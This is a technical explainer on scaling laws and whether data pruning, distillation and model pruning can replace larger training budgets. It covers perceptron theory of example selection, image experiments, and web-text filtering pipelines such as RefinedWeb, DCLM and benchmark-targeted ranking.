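# Whether data pruning, distillation and model pruning can replace larger training budgets

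## Training budgets, scaling laws and what replacing scale would mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. It predicts better when it has more adjustable numbers and is trained on more text with more computation. Since about 2020, developers have relied on this pattern, using short formulas called scaling laws to forecast how much a model will improve. The improvement is dependable but very expensive. Data pruning (training on better-chosen text), distillation (training a small model on a large model's outputs) and model pruning (cutting parts out of a large trained model) all offer some of it at lower cost. How much of a larger training budget they can replace depends on what that budget would achieve.

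### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count, $N$, is the model's size. Models process text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and $D$ is the number of tokens in training. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

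Developers still use loss to guide their work. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common measure for the industry and published OpenAI's record. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's loss curve. Loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw text. It doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows, so a saving measured in loss applies only to pretraining.

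Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The estimate in general use comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Passing one token through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $2N$ operations. Working backwards through the network, to find how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many. Training on one token thus costs about $6N$, and a whole run costs

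$$C \approx 6ND.$$

The shortcut is accurate enough for most purposes. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a full count of operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count ranged from 1% lower to 10% higher than the shortcut's estimate.

### The scaling law and the best split of a budget

The same team trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

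$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would incur because text is partly unpredictable. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss that the best possible network of $N$ parameters would have compared with the perfect predictor. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the further loss from training on only $D$ tokens, and for only as many steps as $D$ tokens allow. These two terms make up the reducible loss, which is the only part that a larger training budget can shrink.

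At a fixed budget the product $ND$ is fixed, so adding parameters means training on fewer tokens. Compute-optimal training uses the split with the lowest loss, which occurs where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that, as the budget grows, parameters and tokens should therefore increase at about the same rate and their ratio should hardly change. In practice the ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

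Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that the best model size grows with compute as $C^{0.73}$, so ten times the compute should go to a model with about 5.5 times the parameters, trained on only 1.8 times the text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. The team noted that this comparison rests on a single pair of large training runs.

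Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for the large error in the 2020 estimate. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, make a better case that the error arose because the 2020 parameter count left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. In small models, this table holds a large share of the parameters. When Pearce and Song trained five tiny models, the best model size grew with compute as $C^{0.49}$ with all parameters counted and as $C^{0.74}$ without the embeddings, close to the two published estimates.

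The 2022 constants also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, extracted the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and traced the discrepancy mainly to an optimizer that had stopped too early. Their values are $E = 1.82$ (previously 1.69), $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. These restore the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original fit had implied about 70. The table applies the corrected law to three ways of using roughly the same compute, between 5 and 6 × 10²³ FLOPs. The third model is hypothetical.

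| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Small model | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 0.182 | 0.032 | 2.031 |

Gopher was held back mostly by too little text, whereas the small model is held back by too few parameters. Developers still build models like it on purpose, training them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small network is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Its loss is worse than Chinchilla's for the same training compute, but each use takes a tenth of the compute. By this law, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text would still level off at a loss of about 2.00, equal to Gopher's and worse than Chinchilla's, although this extrapolates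 well beyond the fitted runs. More text cannot remove the penalty for small size, and that penalty is the obstacle to giving a small model a large model's abilities.

The correction moved $E$, the estimated irreducible loss, by 0.12, and Chinchilla's reducible loss is only 0.16. Nobody knows the irreducible loss of text well enough to say exactly how much further the loss can fall.

### Compute multipliers

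Savings from a new method are hard to read off a loss curve, so researchers convert them into compute. The compute multiplier is the compute that the baseline needs to reach some loss, divided by the compute that the improved method needs to reach the same loss. In the notation of Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, it is

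$$\pi(\ell) = \frac{C_A(\ell)}{C_B(\ell)},$$

where $A$ is the baseline, $B$ the new method and $\ell$ the loss that both must reach. Gopher supplies an example. On the corrected law, a run with the best split would match Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, so better allocation alone had a multiplier of about 2 at that scale.

Under compute-optimal training, the scaling law reduces to a function of the compute budget, $L(C) = E + K C^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. A method can improve on this curve in three ways, and one multiplier measured at one budget is not enough to distinguish them.

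A method may have a constant multiplier $m$, so that it behaves like $m$ times the compute at every scale. The reducible loss is then always smaller by the same factor, $m^{-\gamma}$, which depends heavily on the exponent $\gamma$. When the fit includes a floor, the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.178}$, according to Pearce and Song. At that rate, a fivefold multiplier removes about 25% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times more compute. The gain still looks small in absolute terms. At Chinchilla's budget, five times the compute would lower the loss from 1.974 to about 1.935. Kaplan and colleagues reported a much smaller exponent, 0.05, but they fitted it to the entire loss, in a formula without a floor. If the reducible loss fell that slowly, a fivefold multiplier would cut it by about 8%, and halving it would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times more compute.

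A better exponent helps more than a fixed multiplier because its advantage grows with the budget. If a method raised $\gamma$ from 0.178 to 0.20, its multiplier would increase by a third with every tenfold increase in compute. After a millionfold increase, a method that began with no advantage would have a multiplier of about 5.5.

The remaining possibility is that the new curve levels off at a lower loss than the baseline's. Beyond some point, no amount of baseline training can then match the new method, and the multiplier is infinite. This should not happen with unlimited fresh text, since $E$ depends on the text and not on the method. But with a fixed model size or a fixed stock of text, ordinary training levels off well above $E$, so another method could level off lower. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) therefore proposes judging training recipes by the estimated asymptote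 of their scaling law.

Most known improvements give about the same gain at every scale. Chen and colleagues cite the Muon optimizer, which is about 40% more compute-efficient than its predecessor across scales. In one exception they report, the gain from adding layers to a network during training grew with scale, from a multiplier of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 1.8 at twelve times that budget, with a projected 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOPs. The best-known exception is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the design it displaced, to reach one loss target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Most of the other changes they tested, such as newer activation functions and normalization, each reduced compute by less than a factor of 2.

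The gains from different improvements also overlap. In the same experiments, the individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the measured combined gain was about 8. The largest models tested had only 29 million parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to modern sizes, but there is little reason to expect the gains from pruned data and distillation to multiply.

A model's loss on a test text depends partly on how closely its training text resembles that test, so comparisons between datasets often use benchmark scores instead. Using such scores, Patel and Han (2026) estimated in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that better data gave a 12-fold gain from 2019 to 2025 at a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, compared with 3.7-fold for better models.

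### The three methods

Data pruning means ranking training examples by a score and discarding some of them before training. For web text, it is usually called filtering, and the score may come from simple rules, a small classifier or another language model. In the scaling law, data pruning does not change $N$, but it changes how much each of the $D$ tokens reduces the loss.

In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position is the single token that came next in the text. Distillation replaces that target with the full probability distribution that a trained model, the teacher, assigns to possible next tokens. The new model, the student, learns to match this distribution, so it also learns which other tokens were plausible.

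Model pruning removes parameters from a large trained model, usually followed by more training to recover lost performance. Structured pruning removes whole layers, channels or attention heads, which leaves a smaller dense network. Sparse pruning sets individual weights to zero and keeps the network's shape. In both cases, the pruned model starts with weights from the large model instead of the random weights used when training from scratch.

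### Three meanings of replacing scale

All of these methods depend on something that someone has already spent resources to produce, whether a scored dataset, a teacher model or a large model to prune. People who claim that these methods "replace scale" often mix up three questions.

A team that downloads an open model and wants a smaller one needs to know whether the method saves compute once its compute-intensive input exists. The team spends no compute training the large model, so the fair comparison is with a small model trained from scratch on the team's remaining budget.

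A method that saves compute in the final training run may save none overall once the total includes the compute used to produce its inputs, such as a teacher model's outputs or data scores. Even excluding the teacher's own training, a forward pass through a 70-billion-parameter teacher takes 140 billion operations per token, while training a 7-billion-parameter student on that token takes 42 billion. Much then depends on reuse, because a developer who scores a dataset once and trains twenty models on it can divide the scoring compute among all twenty. The same holds for a teacher that trains many students or also serves customers.

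Strictly, a method reaches results that no larger ordinary training budget could reach only if it lowers the loss floor. If it improves compute efficiency by a constant factor $m$, a baseline with $m$ times the compute matches it. A better scaling exponent can also be matched in principle, but the extra compute required keeps growing and eventually exceeds what anyone could obtain. A method can also meet this condition for a small model but not for the best model a developer could build. For example, it might bring a 7-billion-parameter network below the loss that ordinary training would reach at that size, while a 70-billion-parameter network could still do everything better.

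The answers can differ for the same method. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a law for the student's loss. They found that distillation beats supervised pretraining when a teacher already exists, up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. If the teacher has to be trained first and will be used for only one student, supervised pretraining is the better use of the training budget. With enough data or compute, distillation did not reach a lower loss than supervised pretraining.

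## The theory that choosing examples can beat a power law

More text lowers the loss slowly. In the corrected scaling law the data penalty is $B/D^{0.366}$, so halving it takes between six and seven times as many tokens. The law describes text drawn from the same source, in effect at random. Random draws repeat themselves, so once a model has learned what is common in its data, another typical example teaches it little.

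Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, trace the power law to this redundancy. They argue that if a developer could recognise the informative examples and train only on those, the error would fall exponentially with the number of examples. The claim is ambitious, since most improvements give only a constant multiplier. It rests on a mathematical model simple enough to solve.

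### A student, a teacher and a ranking

The model is a perceptron, the simplest kind of classifier. It multiplies each of $N$ input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum. One perceptron, with a fixed weight vector $T$, labels the data. The theory calls it the teacher, although it only supplies labels and is unrelated to the teachers used in distillation. Each input $x$ consists of independent Gaussian random numbers, and its label is $y = \mathrm{sign}(T\cdot x)$. A second perceptron, the student, gets the labelled examples and has to recover the direction of $T$. Its test error depends only on the angle between its weights and the teacher's:

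$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos R,$$

where $R$ is the cosine of that angle. A student that is 18 degrees off mislabels 10% of new inputs.

The pool holds $P$ examples, or $\alpha_{\text{tot}} = P/N$ per weight. Pruning it takes four steps:

1. Train a rough "probe" perceptron on the pool for a few epochs, which gives weights $J$.
2. Compute each example's margin, $J\cdot(yx)$. An example with a large margin lies far from the probe's decision boundary, on the correct side, and counts as easy. A small margin marks a hard example.
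3. Keep the fraction $f$ of examples with the smallest margins. This leaves $\alpha_{\text{prune}} = f\alpha_{\text{tot}}$ examples per weight.
4. Train a new student to completion on what remains, so that it classifies every kept example correctly with the widest possible margin $\kappa$.

Suppose first that the probe matches the teacher, so the ranking is perfect. Let $z = T\cdot x$, with $T$ scaled to unit length, be an example's position relative to the true boundary. Across the pool $z$ follows a Gaussian curve, and pruning cuts that curve down to a band around zero:

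$$p(z) = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{f\sqrt{2\pi}} \quad\text{for } |z|\le\gamma,$$

with $\gamma$ just wide enough to hold the fraction $f$. In every other direction the data stay as they were. Sorscher and colleagues then compute the volume of all student weight vectors that classify the kept examples with a margin of at least $\kappa$. As $\kappa$ rises, the volume shrinks until only one student remains. They average its logarithm over random datasets with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and arrive at two equations for $R$ and $\kappa$:

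$$1-R^2=\alpha\,\big\langle(\kappa-t)_+^2\big\rangle,\qquad R=\alpha\,\Big\langle\frac{|z|-Rt}{1-R^2}\,(\kappa-t)_+\Big\rangle.$$

Here $\alpha$ is $\alpha_{\text{prune}}$, and the brackets denote an average over $z$ and over a Gaussian variable $t$ with mean $R|z|$ and variance $1-R^2$. The subscript plus means that only cases with $t$ below $\kappa$ count. Pruning affects the equations only through $p(z)$. When $f=1$, the equations reduce to the textbook result for random data. Simulated perceptrons with 200 weights closely match the predicted curves.

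### Information per example

The same volume explains why error falls as a power law with random data. Let $S$ be the logarithm of the volume of students that agree with all the labels so far, divided by the number of weights, $N$. Adding one example per weight lowers $S$ by $I$, the information gained. A volume in $N$ dimensions grows as the $N$th power of its width, so the width and the error both scale roughly as $e^{S}$.

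For random examples, $I$ falls as $1/\alpha$. A new example rules out a candidate boundary only if the remaining candidates classify it differently, and as they converge, fewer random inputs land between them. Adding up the shrinking values of $I$ gives $S \approx -\ln\alpha$ and an error proportional to $1/\alpha$.

For perfectly ranked hard examples, $I$ settles at 1 nat per example as the kept fraction shrinks. $S$ then falls linearly, and the error falls at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha_{\text{prune}}}$. But a yes-or-no label can carry at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so the rest has to come from the ranking. Knowing that an example lies next to the teacher's boundary reveals something about where the boundary is. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge that the probe supplies partial information about the target, but the exponential curve leaves out the resources needed to obtain that information.

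### When to keep hard examples and when to keep easy ones

A hard example lies almost at right angles to $T$. It fixes the boundary precisely in one direction but gives little information about the overall direction of $T$, so a student with only a few hard examples can fit them all and still get the boundary badly wrong. An easy example lies far from the boundary, so $yx$ points roughly the same way as $T$, and averaging $yx$ over even a few easy examples gives a usable first estimate of $T$.

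The equations confirm this. In a small pool, keeping the hardest examples does worse than keeping random ones, and it is better to keep the easiest. The student can learn the rough direction anyway in a large pool, so the hard examples are more useful there. As $\alpha_{\text{prune}}$ grows, the best band of margins moves steadily closer to the boundary. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on subsets of the CIFAR-10 image collection. They suspect that earlier researchers missed it because they had only pruned large datasets.

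Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, proves a version of the switch for linear classifiers trained with squared error. With a perfect ranking and far fewer examples than weights, the best choice is to keep the easiest 54%. When examples far outnumber weights, the best choice is to keep only about $2N$ examples from a thin band close to the boundary, however large the pool. The test error is then about $0.23\,N/P$, whereas with training on everything it falls only as $\sqrt{N/P}$. Part of this gain comes from making up for squared error's poor use of plentiful data. The maximum-margin student of Sorscher and colleagues already reaches the $1/P$ rate without pruning.

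The labels also have to be accurate. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) let an imperfect source label the training data. Its mistakes cluster near the boundary, so hard examples are mislabeled most often, and with a good ranking the easy ones are better to keep. They compared "keep hard" with random selection in four simulated conditions. Using all the data gave the lowest error in three of them, and pruning did better only when data was plentiful and labels were accurate. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they used one model both to label the images and to rank them. Keeping easy images worked better when that model had been trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had been trained on all 1.2 million.

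### The cost of the exponential curve

If a developer keeps a fixed fraction $f$ of the pool, the error drops exponentially at first and then returns to the ordinary $1/\alpha_{\text{prune}}$ law, so pruning gives no lasting improvement in the exponent. To stay on the exponential curve, the developer has to discard a larger share each time the pool grows. Each size of kept set has a best $f$, which falls as the kept set grows.

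The pool therefore grows much faster than the kept set. In Dohmatob's setting the lowest error that any choice of margins can reach is $0.23\,N/P$, so cutting the error tenfold takes a pool ten times as large, even if the student trains on the same number of examples as before. An error that falls exponentially in the kept examples requires a pool that grows exponentially, and every example in it has to be collected and scored. Sorscher and colleagues also plotted the perceptron's error against computing time and again found an exponential saving, but they counted only the time to fit the final student. They propose spreading the work of scoring over many models trained on one pruned "foundation dataset", which works only if the same selection suits them all.

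With an imperfect ranking, the error no longer follows the exponential curve. If the probe is off by an angle $\theta$, the examples it ranks hardest lie near its own boundary, not the teacher's. Their average squared distance from the teacher's boundary doesn't fall below $\sin^2\theta$, however few of them the developer keeps. With a large pool, pruning therefore stops lowering the error once the fraction kept reaches a minimum, $f_{\min}$, which is 24% when $\theta$ is 10 degrees and 46% when it is 20 degrees.

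Even a probe that is only 10 degrees off, which classifies 94% of inputs correctly, justifies discarding only about three quarters of the pool. Beyond that point the power law returns with a better constant, so in the long run pruning with such a probe only reduces the compute needed by a constant factor. A lasting exponential gain would need a probe whose error shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, and a probe with zero error would already be the classifier that training is meant to produce.

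### Experiments on images

Sorscher and colleagues tested the predictions on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they trained ten probe networks for 20 or 40 epochs and ranked each image by the average size of the networks' errors on it, known as its EL2N score. They then trained new ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on the hardest images, varying the size of the initial pool and the fraction of it they kept. For ImageNet, they trained 97 larger ResNet-50 networks and ranked images by a memorization score, which measures how much a network's confidence in the right label depends on having that image in its training set.

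In all three cases the best combinations of pool and fraction beat the power law that fitted unpruned data. The evidence for an exponential is strongest on SVHN, where the team trained 300 more networks near the best achievable curve and found that an exponential fitted it much better than a power law. SVHN also reproduced the effect of a poor ranking: the error stayed above a power-law limit with a probe trained for 4 epochs, but fell below it with one trained for 40. On ImageNet the curve visibly bent away from a power law when examples were ranked by memorization score, and bent less when they were ranked by EL2N. All these curves cover a limited range of dataset sizes, so they can't show that the error would keep falling faster than a power law beyond that range.

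Sorscher and colleagues leave unclear how much compute their ImageNet runs saved, because they describe the length of the runs in two incompatible ways. One description gives every network the same number of training steps, and the other gives every network the same number of epochs. A smaller dataset reduces compute only under the second. In a separate test, they discarded 20% of ImageNet and reached 90.2% accuracy after training for the usual number of epochs. Adding back about half of the saved steps raised accuracy to roughly 90.5%, and more steps brought no further gain.

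They also compared ten ranking metrics on ImageNet, eight from earlier work and two of their own. The table gives the top-5 accuracy for some of them, which is the share of test images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Training on the full dataset gave 90.8%.

| Ranking metric | 80% kept | 70% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 89.9 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| Memorization | 90.7 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
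| Disagreement in a large ensemble (active learning) | 90.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| EL2N, 20 probe networks | 89.7 | 90.4 | 88.7 |
| Number of ten models that misclassify the image | 89.1 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| Self-supervised prototypes | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 |

Retraining the same network from different random weights changes its accuracy by about half a point either way, so many of these differences mean little. No metric's selection of 60% of the images matched the accuracy of the full dataset, and the best selection beat a random one by only 1.2 points. ImageNet is hard to prune because its creators had already removed many uninformative images.

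The team developed the self-supervised metric because memorization scores require training many networks and all eight earlier metrics need labels. It uses a network trained on unlabelled images to turn each picture into a vector, then groups the vectors into 1,000 clusters. A picture close to the centre of its cluster is typical and so counts as easy, while one far from every centre counts as hard. The metric did as well as memorization as long as at least about 70 or 80% of the data was kept, and changing the number of clusters roughly tenfold in either direction had little effect.

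Data pruning was more effective for pretrained networks. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet did as well when fine-tuned on a chosen 10% of CIFAR-10 as when fine-tuned on all of it.

### Two arguments that selection has limits

Any rule that keeps some kinds of example and drops others changes the distribution of the data. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) bases its objection on this change. It studies methods that score each example separately and keep the best-scoring fraction $r$. As the pool grows without limit, the kept examples follow a new distribution, and training on them converges to the best model for that distribution. The paper calls a method valid if the resulting model also becomes as good as possible on the original data, which can happen only if some model is optimal for both distributions. Random pruning is always valid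 because it doesn't change the distribution. With an invalid scoring method, some error remains no matter how much data is added, so random pruning eventually outperforms it.

The proofs assume independent examples, a fixed family of models, a continuous loss and training that always finds the best weights. The often-quoted threshold of 30% comes not from these proofs but from a benchmark by Guo and colleagues (2022), in which random selection outperformed most scoring methods when 30% of the data or less was kept. Ayed and Hayou suggest filling 90% of the data budget with the top-scoring examples and 10% with random ones, which are used to correct the shift. They offer this as an illustration and don't claim that it beats the power law.

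The objection doesn't apply to the perceptron theory because the student can match the teacher exactly and the labels contain no noise, so the teacher's weights fit every possible subset perfectly. Selection can affect how fast the student learns but not what it should learn. A model that can't fit everything, however, has to make some errors to avoid others, and pruning changes which ones it makes. Something like this happened on ImageNet. Every metric left some classes with far fewer images than others, which lowered accuracy until Sorscher and colleagues guaranteed each class at least half of its fair share.

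In *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics*, Zhang and Du (2025) break the function to be learned into infinitely many patterns, or modes, ordered by how strongly they appear in the data. The strength of mode $k$ falls as $k^{-b}$, with $b>1$, and the model learns the strong modes first. After training time $t$ it has learned roughly the first $t^{\rho/b}$ modes, where $\rho$ depends on the learning process. Data selection gives each point a weight between 0 and some ceiling $C$, which can strengthen a mode by at most a factor of $C$ and so can't slow the decay of the whole series. A fixed selection rule may therefore speed up learning for a time, but it doesn't improve the exponent.

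Zhang and Du also claim that the exponent stays exactly the same, but they do not fully prove this, and it conflicts with their own remark that bad pruning can make the decay steeper. Their argument that the exponent cannot improve under a fixed ceiling is sound. Keeping a fraction $f$ of the examples effectively gives each kept example a weight of $1/f$, so the ceiling is fixed when $f$ is fixed, and the result agrees with the perceptron theory. It is also consistent with the exponential curve, which requires $f$ to shrink towards zero and the ceiling to rise without limit.

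A selector that changes during training could do better. An ideal one would give no weight to the modes the model has already learned and spread all the weight over the rest. The model would then learn about $t^{\rho}$ modes in time $t$, which for $b=2$ is the square of the number it would otherwise learn. Nobody can build this selector, because it would require knowing at every moment which modes the model has not yet learned, and a real example mixes many modes that selection cannot separate. Zhang and Du suggest that rescoring examples with the current model partly approximates the ideal selector, but they ran no experiments to measure how closely.

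### Language models

None of these works demonstrates exponential scaling in a language model. Sorscher and colleagues trained only on images. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. Dohmatob and colleagues reinterpret results that others had published for Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 59,000 worked solutions, the model solved 53.3% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It solved 56.7% after fine-tuning on 1,000 of those solutions, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. More data still helped on the hardest AIME questions, where scores rose from 28.4% after 1,000 examples to 64.9% after a million.

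Dohmatob and colleagues attribute the difference to the model already being strong on average problems and weak on hard ones. This explanation fits their theory, but they applied the theory after the fact and had no independent measure of the model's strength in the sense the theory requires. Since the model had already gone through a full pretraining run, the result also provides little evidence about whether selection could replace one.

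The exponential result also depends on noiseless labels, which pretraining lacks. The same passage can continue in many ways, and some of the text with the highest loss is hard only because it is garbled or random. A ranking by difficulty would put such text near the top. Practical filters for web text mostly aim to remove bad documents rather than easy ones.

If selection reduces only the data penalty, as the scaling law suggests, even perfect selection would leave part of the loss unchanged. For Chinchilla, the data penalty is 0.075. Removing it would lower the predicted loss from 1.974 to about 1.90, a level that ordinary compute-optimal training would need roughly 40 times the compute to reach. The size penalty of 0.081 would remain.

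## How much compute better-chosen web text saves

How much compute a web-text filter saves depends on which documents its developers count as useful. A model trained on well-filtered web text gets benchmark scores similar to those of a model trained with about two to five times the compute on web text that has had only basic cleaning. This multiple varies widely between benchmarks and probably changes with the training budget.

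### From Common Crawl to a training set

Most large web datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive holding petabytes of web pages. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, turned it into five trillion tokens of English text in five stages:

1. Block unwanted sites, using a list of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address.
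2. Extract the main text of each page, without its menus, advertisements and footers.
3. Detect the language and drop pages that are not in English. This leaves 48% of the documents.
4. Apply simple rules. These remove documents with heavy repetition, abnormal length or too many symbols, and cut stray lines such as like counters and navigation buttons. This leaves 23%.
5. Remove near-duplicate documents, repeated passages and pages that the crawler visited more than once. A little over a tenth of the original documents survive.

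RefinedWeb is a web-text dataset built without learned quality filters, because these can introduce biases. Even so, models trained on it alone did better than models trained with the same compute on The Pile, which adds books, technical papers and other hand-picked sources to web text.

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) added a learned filter at the end of a similar pipeline. They started with a pool of 240 trillion tokens from all of Common Crawl before 2023. After applying RefinedWeb's rules and removing duplicates, they scored every remaining document with fastText, a very small classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It was trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and half were good examples taken from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply and from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection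 of instructions and answers. They kept the top-scoring 10% to form DCLM-Baseline, a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool.

They compared filters by training models of 1.4 billion parameters and averaging the results on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The score was 27.5 without a quality filter and 30.2 with a fastText classifier. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful gave 28.6. Ranking pages by how many links lead to them, as search engines do, gave 26.1, which is worse than no filter. Keeping the text that a small language model found easiest to predict gave 29.0, although Sorscher and colleagues' perceptron theory implies that hard examples should be kept when data is plentiful. Replacing Common Crawl's own extracted text with the output of a better tool raised the score by more than three points, about as much as the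 classifier did.

The choice of good examples mattered even more. Models of 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with the Reddit and OpenHermes examples, compared with 35.7 with examples from Wikipedia. Human judgements of quality were a poor guide. Li and colleagues found their recipe by trying candidates and checking benchmark scores.

Scoring the text can take little compute. The language model in the "easiest to predict" filter had 154 million parameters and used about 0.3 billion operations per token. A developer who keeps one token in ten has to score ten tokens for each one used in training, which adds 3 billion operations per training token. That is 7% of the 42 billion that a 7-billion-parameter model needs to train on the token. Scoring with FastText takes far less compute.

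In their best-known result, Li and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter model with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B. Their model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline plus code and mathematics, used 6.6 times less compute than Llama. It scored 63.7% on MMLU against Llama's 66.2%, and its average score across 53 tasks was within a point of Llama's.

That factor doesn't measure how much compute filtering saves. Meta hasn't published Llama 3's training data, so nobody can say how differently the two teams filtered. Meta also trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, far beyond the compute-optimal amount, where extra compute achieves little. On the corrected scaling law, Llama's extra parameters and tokens would lower the loss by about 0.037. Splitting compute optimally between parameters and tokens would give the same improvement with only about 2.5 times the compute.

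### What a quality classifier selects

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that it is misleading to describe a quality classifier, as developers often do, as a way to find web text that resembles a trusted reference set. They trained classifiers on several reference sets, used each one to select varying shares of a large web corpus, and trained models of 350 million parameters on the selections. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but did not reliably lower the loss on the reference text. For most reference sets, that loss fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. For two of them, the strictest filters left it higher than no filtering did.

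The classifier's score explains this. If $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability of document $x$ in the reference set and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ its probability in the web corpus, an ideal classifier gives the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}.$$

The filter ranks documents by the ratio $p_{\text{ref}}/p_{\text{web}}$, so a document can rank at the top because it is very unlike ordinary web text, even if it is not typical of the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one reference set into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the highest-scoring tenth fell steadily, while the loss on the lowest-scoring tenth rose sharply. The highest-scoring tenth was also the most similar to ARC-Easy. So the filter works mainly by removing text that resembles most web text, and it makes the model worse on part of the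 reference set.

They also tried resampling web text to match the reference set as closely as possible. When the reference set was instruction data, this gave a lower loss on the reference text than the classifier did, but worse benchmark scores.

One of their more striking claims is weaker than it sounds, because the experiment behind it mostly compares a loose filter with a strict one. They report that a model trained on filtered text reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for one trained directly on a "high-quality" set large enough to need no repetition. The "high-quality" set was the top 20% of the web corpus according to an earlier classifier, and the filtered text was the top 1% according to a classifier trained on that set.

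Classifiers can also pick up accidental features. One reference set consisted of short documents, and its classifier gave high scores to short web pages. A multiplier based on benchmark scores therefore doesn't mean that the model predicts good text better in general.

### Ranking text by its similarity to benchmarks

If benchmark scores decide which filter wins, a developer could aim at the benchmarks directly. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, do this with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR:

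1. Take 10 million documents from the pool, less than 0.1% of it, and more than 14,000 benchmark questions with their answers. An embedding model turns each document and each question into a vector, so that similar texts get similar vectors.
2. For each question, rank all the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank that any question gives it, so it needs to be very close to one question, not moderately close to many.
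3. Train a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10% of the sample, apply it to the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

Scoring documents by their average similarity to all the questions works much worse, lowering accuracy from 62.2% to 58.2% in a test with 7-billion-parameter models.

Mizrahi and colleagues took their questions only from the benchmarks' training sets. Using the test questions instead, or removing text that overlapped with the tests, made almost no difference, so leaked answers don't explain the gains.

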